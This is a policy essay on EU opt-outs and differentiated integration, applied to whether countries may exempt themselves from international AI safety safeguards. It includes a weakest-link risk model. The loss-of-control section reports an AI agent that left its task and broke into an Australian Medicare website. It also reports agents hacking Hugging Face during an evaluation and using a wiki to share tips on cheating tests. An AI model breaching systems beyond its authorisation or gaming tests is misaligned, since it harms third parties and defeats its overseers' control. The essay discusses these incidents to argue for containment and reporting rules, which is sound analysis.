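In *The European Union as a System of Differentiated Integration* (working paper 2014, journal article 2015), Schimmelfennig, Leuffen and Rittberger tried to explain why the EU has so many opt-outs. They followed 18 policy areas from 1956 to 2013. Until the late 1980s, nearly all members took part in every common policy, and non-members took part in none. From the mid-1990s, more than half of the areas had at least one member that didn't take part or one non-member that did. Opt-outs multiplied while European integration was speeding up, with common policies becoming stronger and more widespread.

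Their explanation combines interdependence with politicization. Interdependence leads governments that can't get what they want alone, and companies that trade across borders, to demand common rules. Politicization limits how far governments can meet this demand. Once the public is arguing about a common policy, a government may have to win a referendum on it, or may lose votes to a party that campaigns against it. The arguments tend to be fiercest over *core state powers*, such as the army, the currency and the police, and in countries where many people identify with their own nation but not with Europe.

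The outcome then depends largely on whether politicization differs between countries. If the public is equally hostile everywhere, no government can move ahead and the common rules stay weak. If only some publics are hostile, the other governments can go ahead without those countries. Schimmelfennig and his two colleagues distinguish six combinations. In the table, a "strong" rule is one that governments can pass by majority vote or that an EU body decides, and a "weak" rule needs every government's agreement.

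| | Interdependence | Politicization | Does politicization differ between countries? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Yes | Strong rules, with opt-outs |
| 2 | High | High | No | Weak rules for everyone |
| 3 | High | Low | – | Strong rules for all members, and sometimes for non-members |
| 4 | Low | High | Yes | Weak rules, with opt-outs |
| 5 | Low | High | No | Weak rules for everyone |
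| 6 | Low | Low | – | Weak rules for everyone |

They draw several hypotheses from this. Strong common rules require high interdependence, but interdependence alone isn't enough to produce them. When interdependence is high, members will opt out if and only if politicization differs between countries. Strong rules without opt-outs require both high interdependence and low politicization. Finally, a country whose voters would never accept EU membership may still adopt a single EU policy if it depends heavily on the EU in that area and its voters don't much care about the policy.

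Countries also differ in how much they depend on one another, but Schimmelfennig and colleagues think this matters less. A country that needs a deal less than the others can demand better terms, and the deal can still go through if everybody gains. Bargaining is much harder with voters who see the national currency as part of who they are.

The popular claim therefore fits only the third row of the table. In the first row, high interdependence helps explain why opt-outs exist, because without it there would be no strong rule to opt out of. The three political scientists even expected opt-outs to remain as long as interdependence kept growing.

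A shared format for AI incident reports would probably belong in the third row, because every regulator would gain from reading the others' reports and few voters would have an opinion about the format. Police face recognition belongs in the first row, since policing is a core state power and some publics care about it much more than others. A testing rule for frontier models could change rows. It might start as a technical matter and become a public dispute once a president attacks AI regulation in his speeches, as Donald Trump did in Shenzhen.

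The second row shows a risk of abolishing opt-outs altogether. If voters in every country are hostile to a rule, no country ends up with a strong one. If voters are hostile in only some countries, having a strong rule anywhere may require letting those countries stay out. That compromise is worth making for police cameras, but not for containment of dangerous agents if the country that stays out has the laboratories.

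### Trade, money and defence

The working paper tests the theory on three policies. The first is the EU's internal market, where interdependence is high and politicization is low. Its rules apply to every member, apart from temporary exceptions such as limits of up to seven years on the free movement of workers from new eastern members. Norway and Switzerland take part without being members. They couldn't join the EU because voters in both countries had rejected closer ties in referendums, but they needed access to its market because the EU accounted for about three quarters of Norway's external trade and two thirds of Switzerland's.

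Interdependence was also high in monetary policy. Once capital could move freely between members, speculators could more easily attack one currency after another, and companies that traded across borders had more to gain from a single currency. But control over a currency is a core state power. Britain and Denmark obtained exemptions in the Maastricht Treaty, and Sweden stopped preparing to join after its voters rejected the euro. Schimmelfennig and colleagues point out that these countries shared a strong national identity and a long record of Euroscepticism. They were not the countries that depended least on the internal market or whose policies fitted the euro worst. If interdependence made opt-outs untenable, all three should have joined.

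EU members depended little on one another for defence because they relied on NATO and the United States. Common rules stayed weak, governments kept their vetoes, and only Denmark had an exemption. The working paper predicted that more countries, including neutral Ireland, would want an exemption if the EU took real powers over defence.

These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. The three political scientists relied on plausibility rather than measurement to judge whether interdependence and politicization were high. Their explanation of opt-outs centres on differences in politicization between EU countries, but they assumed these differences always exist, so they couldn't check what happens without them. They also say that defence fits either row 4 or row 5, which makes it hard for that case to count against the theory.

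*The Choice for Differentiated Europe* (Winzen and Schimmelfennig 2015) provides better evidence. It lists every occasion between 1993 and 2013 on which a country could have obtained an exemption from a policy area in a treaty, such as Britain and monetary policy at Maastricht, and uses a statistical model to examine which countries did. When existing members revised the treaties, countries with strong, exclusively national identities were more likely to get exemptions, and wealth made no difference. When new countries joined, the poorer ones were more likely to have exemptions, mostly because existing members wanted to exclude them temporarily from some policies, and national identity made no difference. Exemptions were more common in policy areas involving core state powers in both situations, but the effect was twice as strong in treaty revisions.

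How long a country stays outside a common rule probably depends on why it is outside. A country that lacks AI evaluators may join a testing scheme once it has trained some, but hiring more staff won't resolve the objections of a country whose voters oppose the scheme in principle.

### Which benefits attract outsiders

The theory of interdependence and politicization explains which countries opt out at the start. In *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union?* (2001), the political scientist Alkuin Kölliker argued that whether they stay out depends mainly on the type of good the members produce together. Members attract outsiders if they can exclude them from the benefits, and most strongly if each new member also increases the benefits for everyone. If members can't exclude outsiders, the outsiders can free-ride.

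Two invented AI schemes show how this works. In the first, members accept one another's safety certificates, so a company that passes a test in one member country can sell in all of them. A country loses 5 by taking part and gains 1 for each other member. If there are three members, an outsider would gain 3 and lose 5, so it stays out. If there are six, it would gain 6 and lose 5, so it joins. The next country would then gain 7, so it joins too, and so on.

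In the second scheme, members keep AI agents contained during testing. Each country that does so lowers the risk to every country, including itself, by an amount worth 1, and gives up 3. If nine of ten countries take part, the tenth gets a benefit of 9 without joining. If it joined, it would get 10 and give up 3, leaving 7, so it would be worse off by 2. That loss would be the same with three members or thirty. All ten countries are better off if everyone contains agents than if nobody does, but the last country never gains a reason to join as the group grows.

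The hardest case is a *common-pool resource*, which outsiders can use and deplete. Kölliker's example is tax. If a group of countries agrees to tax mobile capital more heavily, some of the capital moves to countries that didn't agree, so each step the group takes makes it more profitable to stay outside. An AI safeguard has a similar effect if it drives laboratories abroad. Step one left out lost business, but that loss strongly affects whether a country will ever want to join.

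Kölliker compared four policies. The single currency, the Schengen area of passport-free travel and the Dublin Convention on asylum claims all offered excludable benefits that grew with membership, and reluctant countries tended to join them. The fourth, tax harmonisation, had made very little progress. A later book extended the comparison to 15 cases in five policy areas, and the results again supported the theory, as Holzinger and Schimmelfennig explain in *Differentiated Integration in the European Union*.

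If Kölliker is right, the externality test is needed most where interdependence gives a country the least reason to end its opt-out. A country that opts out of a rule with non-excludable benefits can harm others while giving up little itself, so its opt-out can last indefinitely. A country that opts out of mutual certificates loses market access and does the members little harm, so they can allow the opt-out and wait for it to end. Safeguards differ in how far their benefits are non-excludable, and members can sometimes add a benefit they can withhold, such as access to their markets.

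The type of good can also change. In *From Club to Commons*, Anghel and Jones (2025) argue that the EU began by producing goods for its members alone but was soon managing common-pool resources that it couldn't easily refuse to outsiders. They trace this change in the single market, the currency, finance and security. An AI arrangement could change in the same way. A group of countries can withhold a list of dangerous software flaws from outsiders, but once so many companies have the list that it leaks, outsiders can read it without joining.

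Relying on excludable benefits is also uncomfortable because they put pressure on outsiders to join. Once the Schengen countries had abolished checks between themselves and tightened them at their outer borders, a neighbour that disliked Schengen's rules had to accept them or do without passport-free travel. If an outsider joins because the members have made staying out unpleasant, its opt-out was unstable, but the outsider was not necessarily wrong to want it. Lord's standard for European opt-outs implies that the pressure may even be a harm for which the members owe the outsider an explanation.

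### The euro from 1999 to 2026

The euro is the most awkward case for Kölliker's theory, though he counted it as a success in 2001. Its benefits can be withheld from non-members and grow as more countries join, so under his theory it should have drawn in the reluctant countries. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig note that the countries that had opted out never joined, and they attribute this to referendums that governments had lost or expected to lose.

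The euro began with 11 of the EU's 15 members and had 18 of 28 by 2014. Bulgaria adopted it in 2026, bringing the number to 21 of 27, and no other candidate is in sight for now, according to Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, a Dow Jones report. Of the six countries still outside, only Denmark has no obligation to join. The European Commission found in June 2026 that none of the other five met the conditions, as reported in HRT's *Nijedna od pet zemalja izvan eurozone ne ispunjava uvjete za jedinstvenu valutu* (2026).

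The ten countries that have adopted the euro since its launch give little support to the claim that outsiders can't stay out. Nine of them joined the EU in 2004 or later, under accession treaties that already obliged them to adopt the euro. The tenth, Greece, had wanted to join from the beginning but had failed to meet the conditions. Neither of the two countries with a legal exemption gave it up. Danish voters rejected the euro in 2000, and Britain still used the pound when it left the EU in 2020.

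Sweden is closer to a hold-out. It has no legal exemption, and its treaty obliges it to adopt the euro. But a country must first spend two years in an exchange-rate scheme, and Sweden has stayed out of it. About 56% of Swedish voters rejected the euro in a 2003 referendum, and the other members have put up with Sweden keeping its own currency ever since.

Public support for adopting the euro varies among the five countries obliged to do so. In a survey from April and May 2026, 80% of Hungarians and 65% of Romanians were in favour, compared with 51% of Swedes, 43% of Poles and 42% of Czechs (The Sofia Globe, *Eurobarometer*, 2026). Hungary and Romania may well join when they meet the conditions. In Poland and Czechia, a government would also have to persuade a doubtful public.

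Staying out seems to have hurt countries less than supporters of the euro expected. A 2010 study by Daniel Naurin and Rutger Lindahl, which Holzinger and Schimmelfennig summarise, found that Denmark, Sweden and Britain did not have a bad reputation among other EU governments and were still well connected in negotiations. Rebecca Adler-Nissen found that British and Danish officials kept some influence even in areas covered by their opt-outs, and that both countries adopted some EU laws they could have ignored.

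Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2019) found in *Grand theories, differentiated integration* that most exemptions from EU rules have been temporary, while those on money and interior policy have lasted more than 20 years. Many of the exemptions that ended were transition periods, which had an end date from the start, so someone who counted every exemption equally would wrongly conclude that opt-outs nearly always end.

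The same caution applies to more recent trends. Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023), in *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union*, observe that the EU's patchwork of exemptions has been consolidating. They attribute this to Britain's departure, the expiry of exemptions from the eastern enlargement, and the lack of new treaties and new members. None of these causes is evidence that interdependence forced a reluctant public to give in.

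### Denmark's defence opt-out

Denmark gave up one of its EU opt-outs in 2022. After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, the other members let Denmark stay out of the EU's defence policy, among other things, and voters accepted the treaty the following year. For almost 30 years, Denmark took no part in EU military missions or in the European Defence Agency. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and within two weeks the Danish government called a referendum on the defence opt-out. On 1 June, about 67% of voters chose to end it.

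Denmark's military exemption is the best European example of interdependence ending an opt-out. The war made Denmark's safety depend more visibly on what its neighbours did, and the exemption began to harm Denmark. The harm fell mainly on Denmark because the other members could run their missions without Danish soldiers.

It helped that Denmark kept most of its independence when it joined. EU defence policy still worked by unanimity, and each country decided for itself whether to send troops, so Denmark gained a say in the policy without giving up a veto. In December 2015, about 53% of Danish voters had refused to relax their exemption from EU justice and police policy, partly because opponents said that it would hand power to Brussels. Because of that exemption, some of the EU's rules on police biometrics still don't apply to Denmark. With much the same voters, Denmark kept two opt-outs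 covering core state powers and gave up a third when a war broke out nearby.

An AI accident might change minds as quickly as the invasion did, but members shouldn't rely on that, because the rule is meant to prevent the accident. Still, the possibility suggests that members should keep the joining process short and simple for a country that changes its mind. Denmark could join the defence policy quickly because the policy already existed and the other members welcomed Denmark.

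### Whether one opt-out leads to others

An opt-out might also fail to last because it spreads to other countries. Christian Jensen and Jonathan Slapin argue that when the most reluctant countries leave a common policy, the remaining members tend to choose stricter rules, because the countries that would have voted against those rules have left. Stricter rules make it harder for the outsiders to join later, and could push the next most reluctant country out as well.

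Suppose five countries rate a rule for strictness from 0 to 10 and want a 1, a 4, a 5, a 7 and an 8. They settle on the middle value, 5, but none of them will accept a rule more than 1 point stricter than it wants. The country that wants a 1 opts out. The middle of the remaining four is 6, which is too strict for the country that wants a 4, so it leaves too. That raises the middle to 7, so the country that wants a 5 also leaves, and the first exemption has reduced the group from five countries to two.

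In *Cascading opt-outs?* (2023), Schimmelfennig and Winzen looked for such cascades in the two policy areas where the EU already had the most opt-outs. The debt crisis hit the euro from 2010, and the migration crisis hit the Schengen and asylum rules in 2015. If opt-outs are weak points where cooperation breaks under strain, cooperation should have broken in these two areas. For each crisis, they compared the exemptions that followed with an estimate of what would have happened without the crisis.

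The euro crisis produced more exemptions than the counterfactual, but the migration crisis did not. The paper's explanation is that a crisis doesn't lead to more opt-outs by itself. The EU responded to the debt crisis with major new treaties and laws for the eurozone that repeated and extended the existing division between insiders and outsiders. On asylum, governments couldn't agree on a thorough reform, so there was little new to opt out of. No country left the euro in either crisis, although Greece came close.

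Two crises are a small sample, but they suggest that after a serious AI accident, the members of a code will probably write stricter rules, and the countries already outside will probably stay out of those too. The gap between members and outsiders would then widen just when the members have become more worried. To limit this, the members could grant an exemption only from the current version of a rule. If they later strengthened the rule, the exempt country would have to ask again.

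Legal status is also an imperfect guide to what countries do. Schilin and Schramm (2025), in *Insider, outsider, or both?*, found that governments often act against their formal position when a problem affects them strongly or their voters object. Eight countries outside the eurozone signed the Fiscal Compact, a treaty meant to strengthen budget discipline inside it, and some also joined in the financial rescue of Ireland. Conversely, eight Schengen countries brought back border checks when large numbers of asylum seekers arrived, and most kept them well beyond the six months provided for in the rules. In a separate study, Schilin found that countries inside and outside the euro acted together on the EU's Covid recovery fund, although earlier research had suggested they would drift apart.

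The list of signatories alone won't show members which countries are cooperating. A country that has opted out of an AI testing rule might still help to trace an escaped agent, while one that has signed everything might quietly stop inspecting its laboratories once a rival gets ahead.

### What may not carry over from Europe

All this evidence comes from one group of fairly rich democracies with a common court, a common market and shared institutions that meet constantly, so it probably applies better to a European AI code than to a worldwide one.

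An EU country that stays out of the euro still has to work with the other members on trade, farming and the budget. If it breaks a rule that binds it, the Commission can take it to court. This keeps its opt-outs small and makes them less worrying to the other members. A country that stayed out of a global AI code might have no other obligations that its neighbours could enforce, so the fact that European opt-outs have been mild is weak evidence that AI opt-outs would be.

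Schimmelfennig thinks opt-outs are easiest to arrange where countries have not integrated before. There are no vetoes to overcome and no shared institutions to defend uniform rules, so willing countries can go ahead, and the outcome depends only on preferences and bargaining power. That describes AI outside Europe quite well. It implies that countries could start a code without waiting for everyone, but also that there would be little pressure on the others to join later.

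He adds that the group has to be large enough to deal with the problem. Twenty countries can run a useful scheme for accepting one another's test certificates, but a containment agreement between them does very little, however stable, if none of them has a frontier laboratory.

A reluctant country also has more leverage while a rule is being written, because it can threaten to block the rule unless it gets an exemption. Once the rule is in force, it needs everyone else's consent to get out. David Cameron faced this problem before the Brexit referendum, when he asked for limits on the free movement of EU workers. The other members refused to exempt Britain alone and offered an emergency brake on benefits that any country could ask to use. Britain already had many opt-outs, and as Malang and Schraff (2023) observe in *How Differentiated Integration Shapes the Constraining Dissensus*, these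 did not keep it in the EU. In a voluntary AI code with an easy exit, the members would have even less to bargain with.

The explanation based on politicization doesn't fit some of the most important countries well, because it depends on voters who can defeat a government in a referendum or an election. The Chinese government doesn't face either, and if it refused a containment rule, the reason would more likely be rivalry with the United States than public anger. In the theory, countries can settle unequal dependence by bargaining because everyone can gain from the deal, but two military rivals may care more about who gains most.

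European researchers have also studied a few famous cases closely. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig warned in 2012 that most research began with cases in which countries had opted out, and that much less was known about similar situations in which no country had. Someone who studies only the euro and Schengen can easily overestimate how often interdependence and public hostility lead to an opt-out.

The biggest difference between European and AI opt-outs is how long a temporary one can safely last. A five-year opt-out is short by European standards, and a country that joins the euro late does the earlier members no lasting damage. In five years, however, an AI company can train several generations of models, and the escape of one model might be enough to cause the disaster. Even if interdependence eventually ended every AI opt-out, that would not justify allowing a dangerous one in the meantime.

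Members therefore have to ask why a country wants to stay out. If it lacks evaluators, an exemption with an end date and some practical help will probably be enough. If its public is opposed in principle, members should assume the exemption is permanent and decide whether they could live with it for 30 years. If it hopes to attract companies, they should judge the exemption by the industry the country might have later, not the one it has today.

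They can also make the exemption depend on the conditions that made it harmless. For a country with no frontier laboratory, the exemption from testing could end automatically when a company there starts to train a model above an agreed size. Nobody would then have to predict whether a laboratory will move in. The country would have to report large training runs, and someone outside it would have to be able to check.

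## Applying the test to catastrophic-risk safeguards

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare et al., 2024) is the fullest attempt so far to sort AI rules by how much they need international agreement. It uses four factors that give governments a reason to cooperate: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity (some governments lack the staff or skills to regulate AI alone), and interoperability (systems and rules in different countries have to work together).

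They applied the factors to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international rules in five: oversight of compute providers (companies that rent out computing power), content provenance (ways of showing where a picture or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management protocols. They found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, suggests leaving those four areas to national rules or lighter coordination. Bengio and colleagues repeat the four factors in their 2026 safety review and note that coordination also has drawbacks.

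Dennis and colleagues assessed externalities alongside the other three factors, so a strong result doesn't mean that opting out would harm anyone. Content provenance, for example, needs a common format because a label attached in Korea is useless in Brazil if software there can't read it, but a country that ignored the format might harm nobody. Conversely, an international rule on chips may have mixed benefits overall, but a country that sells advanced chips to a reckless laboratory still adds to the danger for everyone. The study is a good guide to what governments should negotiate first, but it doesn't settle which commitments can be optional.

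Most of the five areas with strong benefits involve safeguards against catastrophe. Compute providers can help because they can usually tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it has used, without seeing confidential data. *Governing Through the Cloud* used a 2023 American executive order to show how governments could make providers keep such records, and argued that the scheme would have to be international to work well. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a country that had relied on American record-keeping for its safety would have lost it without having a say in the decision.

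To decide which safeguards a country may opt out of, we have to apply the test to particular dangers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four:

- attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- people losing control of a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Tech Policy Press, a company that trains a model with at least 10²⁵ calculations has to write a safety framework, evaluate the model before release, and report incidents by set deadlines. The code applies to companies, but its list of requirements works just as well for judging a country's request to opt out.

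### Weapons that could kill many people

Suppose a country exempts its companies from testing whether their models help people make weapons. A company there releases a model, somebody in a second country uses it to design a pathogen, and an accomplice releases the pathogen in a third. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that attackers can release a weapon far from where they designed it. The exempting country's police may therefore never have a chance to stop the attack.

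Most of the harm would fall abroad, whichever country had the exemption. No country has a fifth of the world's people, so if an epidemic killed at the same rate everywhere, more than four fifths of the deaths would be in other countries. That share would be about 96% for the United States and over 99.99% for Barbados.

A nerve agent doesn't spread from person to person, so an attack might kill people in only one city. But the attacker could be anywhere, and the city is more likely to be abroad than in the exempting country. The exemption probably adds much less to the risk from nuclear weapons, because they need material that no model can supply.

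The evidence is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, but it shows what models can do and doesn't show that anyone has used a model to kill. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that AI systems could reinvent dangerous chemicals. Two years later, companies could not rule out that their newest models would help novices make biological weapons. Even with good instructions, a novice would still have to obtain the materials, produce the pathogen and release it without being caught or infected, and nobody knows how many would succeed.

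Even so, a country with frontier companies may not opt out of these tests. The harm could be disastrous, and disastrous harm meets the legal threshold even when it is unlikely.

### Loss of control and the Medicare breach

The second danger in the code is that people could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. In the worst case, a system could pursue its own aims on computers around the world, and about as large a share of the harm would fall abroad as in an epidemic. Less serious failures of control have already crossed borders.

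Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports these events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament.

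The website held health spending and drug subsidy totals that many researchers use. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Marles added that nobody had asked the agent to break in. The government closed the website and moved the data to more secure systems. AsiaOne dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents put it a month earlier. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might also have affected three other government systems.

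It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened.
- OpenAI waited at least another 29 days before it emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- The prime minister's office heard nine days after that.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). His complaint is fair, though his own government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay.

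The United States had no shared containment rule to opt out of, but the breach shows what an exemption from such a rule could allow. The agent left its task, entered another government's system and copied files, so the route to harm is clear. Australians had no say in how an American company ran its agents, and all the damage was in Australia. The breach therefore counts as an effect abroad.

But the damage in the Medicare case wasn't serious, so if the test looked only at damage, a country could cite the case as evidence that containment hardly matters. What the next agent might reach matters more. Marles compared the website to a yard behind a fence that wasn't particularly high. A hospital's booking system might be just as easy to get into, and an agent that breaks in to finish a task won't necessarily choose the least important system.

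The case also changes an estimate from step two, where a country that wanted an exemption put the yearly chance of an agent escaping at 10%. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in tests (Fortune, 2026). After three such cases at one company, a country with a similar laboratory should put the chance of an escape close to 100%. If its estimates for what happens after an escape stay the same, the yearly chance of disaster rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the figure its neighbours had given.

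However, the country may have to lower its other estimates. If agents often escape but mostly reach routine statistics, the chance that an escaped agent reaches a critical system may be lower than the 10% the country assumed. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that agents escape, but much weaker evidence that escapes lead to disaster.

The case for making incident reporting compulsory is stronger. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a weakness in an Australian government system that Australia was unaware of. That silence counts as cross-border harm because the danger began with OpenAI's agent. A rule that required reports only of serious incidents might not have helped, because nobody can judge how serious an incident is without knowing what happened. Australian officials weren't confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. A better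 rule would require a report whenever an agent enters a foreign system without permission, even if the damage looks small.

### Cyberattacks and manipulation

Cyberattackers choose their targets, and attacker and victim can both be outside the country that exempted the model's developer, so nearly all the damage may fall abroad. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' security analyses, criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also lists misuse and attacks on critical systems among the AI risks that have already caused harm.

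The test should count only the harm an exemption adds. If the exempt company's model is no better at finding software flaws than one that anybody can already download, refusing the exemption protects nobody. If it is a year ahead, attackers get a year's advantage over everyone who hasn't fixed the flaws. A country could therefore reasonably get an exemption from cyber tests for older models but not for its newest ones. The code could set the dividing line simply, by comparing each new model with the best one already available.

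The case for compulsory safeguards is weakest for harmful manipulation, because propagandists can already write persuasive lies without AI. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, which suggests AI makes propaganda cheaper and easier to produce in many languages.

How much of the harm falls abroad also depends on the audience. If a party uses chatbots to mislead its own country's voters, most of the harm stays at home, but if a company sells the same service to a foreign intelligence agency, all of the harm may fall abroad. The members of a code should therefore split the commitment in two. A country shouldn't be able to opt out of rules against covert campaigns aimed at foreign publics, at least when those campaigns interfere with elections or cause panic. Rules on how persuasive a chatbot may be with a country's own citizens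 could be optional, as long as the country respects their human rights.

### One weak link among twenty countries

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall. A storm gets in wherever the wall is lowest, so everyone's safety depends on whoever builds the lowest stretch. Hirshleifer called this a *weakest-link* good. He contrasted it with a *best-shot* good, for which one success is enough, such as a vaccine that one laboratory invents and everybody can use.

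The economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good because the virus could return from any country where it still spread. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. A year later, a woman in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that investigators traced to a laboratory in the building where she worked. Even a country long free of the disease could therefore be the weak link.

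AI safeguards are similar if a failure in one country can harm all of them. Suppose twenty countries have frontier laboratories, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a global disaster. If *p* is a country's yearly chance, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is:

*R = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₀)*

If every *p* is 0.1%, the joint risk is 2.0% a year. If one country drops its safeguards and its *p* rises to 5%, the joint risk rises to 6.8% a year. This raises the chance of at least one disaster over a decade from 18% to about 50%.

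The calculation assumes that the countries' risks are *independent*, so a disaster in one country doesn't change the probability of a disaster in another. It also assumes that the other nineteen countries don't change their behaviour. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly risk while all twenty keep the safeguards | Yearly risk after one drops them |
|---|---|---|
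| Independent risks, and the others change nothing | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Independent risks, and the others reduce theirs to zero | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Disasters happen together, because all the laboratories share the same flaws | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Independent risks, and the others loosen their rules to keep up, to 0.5% each | 2.0% | 13.6% |

The second row gives the best argument against an opt-out. Even if nineteen countries closed all their laboratories, they couldn't offset the risk from the twentieth. The third row shows a pure weakest-link good, because the joint risk always equals that of the least careful country. Real laboratories probably fall between the first and third rows, since they share some but not all of their software and mistakes.

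Barrett observed that weakest-link goods can be easier to provide than others, because a country has good reason to do its part when everyone else has done theirs. This reasoning applies well to the third row, where the last careless country can reduce the joint risk from 5% to 0.1%. It applies less well when the risks are independent, because each country then reduces the risk by about the same amount whatever the others do, which allows the free-riding that Kölliker described.

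Even then, a large country has a selfish reason to keep its safeguards. Using the figures from step two, a country that would bear a tenth of the loss gains only $2 billion a year by opting out, while the extra 4.8 percentage points of risk add about $48 billion a year to its expected loss. For a small country that would bear a thousandth of the loss, the added expected loss is only about $0.5 billion a year, so it gains by opting out. The most worrying requests will therefore come from small countries that could attract a laboratory and from large ones that don't believe the 5% figure.

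### Countries without frontier developers

A country with no frontier laboratory adds nothing to the joint risk today, and a containment rule places almost no burden on it, so it might reasonably ask why it should sign. Ho and colleagues give a reason that applies even to a purely selfish government. AI products and the effects of accidents cross borders so easily that national rules may not protect a country's own people. Signing gives the country some influence over the laboratories that endanger it.

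The other countries also have reasons to want it to sign. A company can engage in the kind of regulatory arbitrage that Lancieri and colleagues describe without moving its staff, by renting computing power in the exempt country and running the work from home. A country with large data centres can therefore matter a good deal even if it has no AI company of its own.

The number of countries able to train dangerous models will probably also grow. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $100,000 in six. Even after more capable models appear, a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous.

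The country doesn't need to take on every duty at once. The automatic trigger from step three is an example of the "if-then" commitments that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, endorsed in his foreword to the 2026 safety review. Until a company there trains a large enough model, the country could take on only the duties that suit its position, such as making data centres keep records, making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, and passing on warnings about incidents.

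Many governments would struggle even to report incidents. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If reporting became compulsory now, most of the 24 would probably fail to comply, including some that support the requirement, so they would need help from better-prepared members.

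### The same methods or the same result

In principle, the externality test requires each country to achieve a result but lets it choose the methods. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) calls this "functional equivalence". Its example is AI bias, which the European Union tackles through legal compliance and South-East Asian countries tackle through voluntary standards and user notices. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) suggests mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's rules without making them identical.

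This is harder for catastrophes. An auditor can check a lending model for bias by comparing its decisions on thousands of applicants. Auditors have no similar way to check that a country's chance of causing a disaster is 0.1% a year. Even if the chance were 5% a year, the country would still have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a disaster.

The other members therefore have to inspect the methods, even if they don't prescribe them. A code could require that agents under test can't reach outside systems, that someone independent of the company checks this, and that the company can stop an agent quickly. One country might enforce these requirements with licences and state inspectors, while another might require insurance and let the insurers inspect. As in step two, a country that prefers a new method should have to show that it works about as well.

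A few things must be the same everywhere, mostly those that governments use to warn each other. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies disagreement about risk as a barrier to cooperation and proposes an international system of risk categories, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1-to-7 scale for nuclear events. Countries understand a rating of 7 the same way even when they regulate their reactors very differently.

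A common severity scale might have helped in the Medicare case. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. If the email had carried an agreed severity level and gone to an agreed contact, the agency would have known sooner whether to call the prime minister's office. A country that wants its own scale loses little by also using the common one, so there is hardly any reason to allow an opt-out.

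### What people who rate these risks low reply

Some critics think the safeguards are in the wrong place. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that safety comes from how people use AI systems and fit them into their work, and that testing a model by itself misses most of this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model, much as email filters stop phishing whether or not an AI wrote the message. If they are right, countries can largely protect themselves, and another country's exemption from testing does them less harm.

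This argument works well for misuse, and the Medicare website clearly needed better protection, but it works less well for containment. Nobody in Australia had chosen to use OpenAI's agent or could have integrated it more carefully into their work. Downstream defences would also have to work in every country, including those that can least afford them, whereas only a few countries have laboratories to contain. Countries need both kinds of defence, and having better filters in Australia would not entitle a Californian laboratory to test them.

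Other critics dispute the numbers. Suppose each of the twenty countries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each year, and dropping the safeguards raises one country's chance to one in 20,000. The joint risk still more than triples, but only from 0.002% to 0.007%. If a disaster costs $10 trillion, the exemption adds about $0.5 billion a year to the world's expected losses, which is less than the $2 billion it earns. Someone who believes these figures can accept the weakest-link argument and still think the safeguards cost too much. The exemption would still impose an uncompensated risk on foreigners, but the critic could reasonably say the risk is too small to justify a veto.

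The World Internet Conference agrees with the critics that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe "remain insufficiently understood". For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release and keeping the ability to shut systems down.

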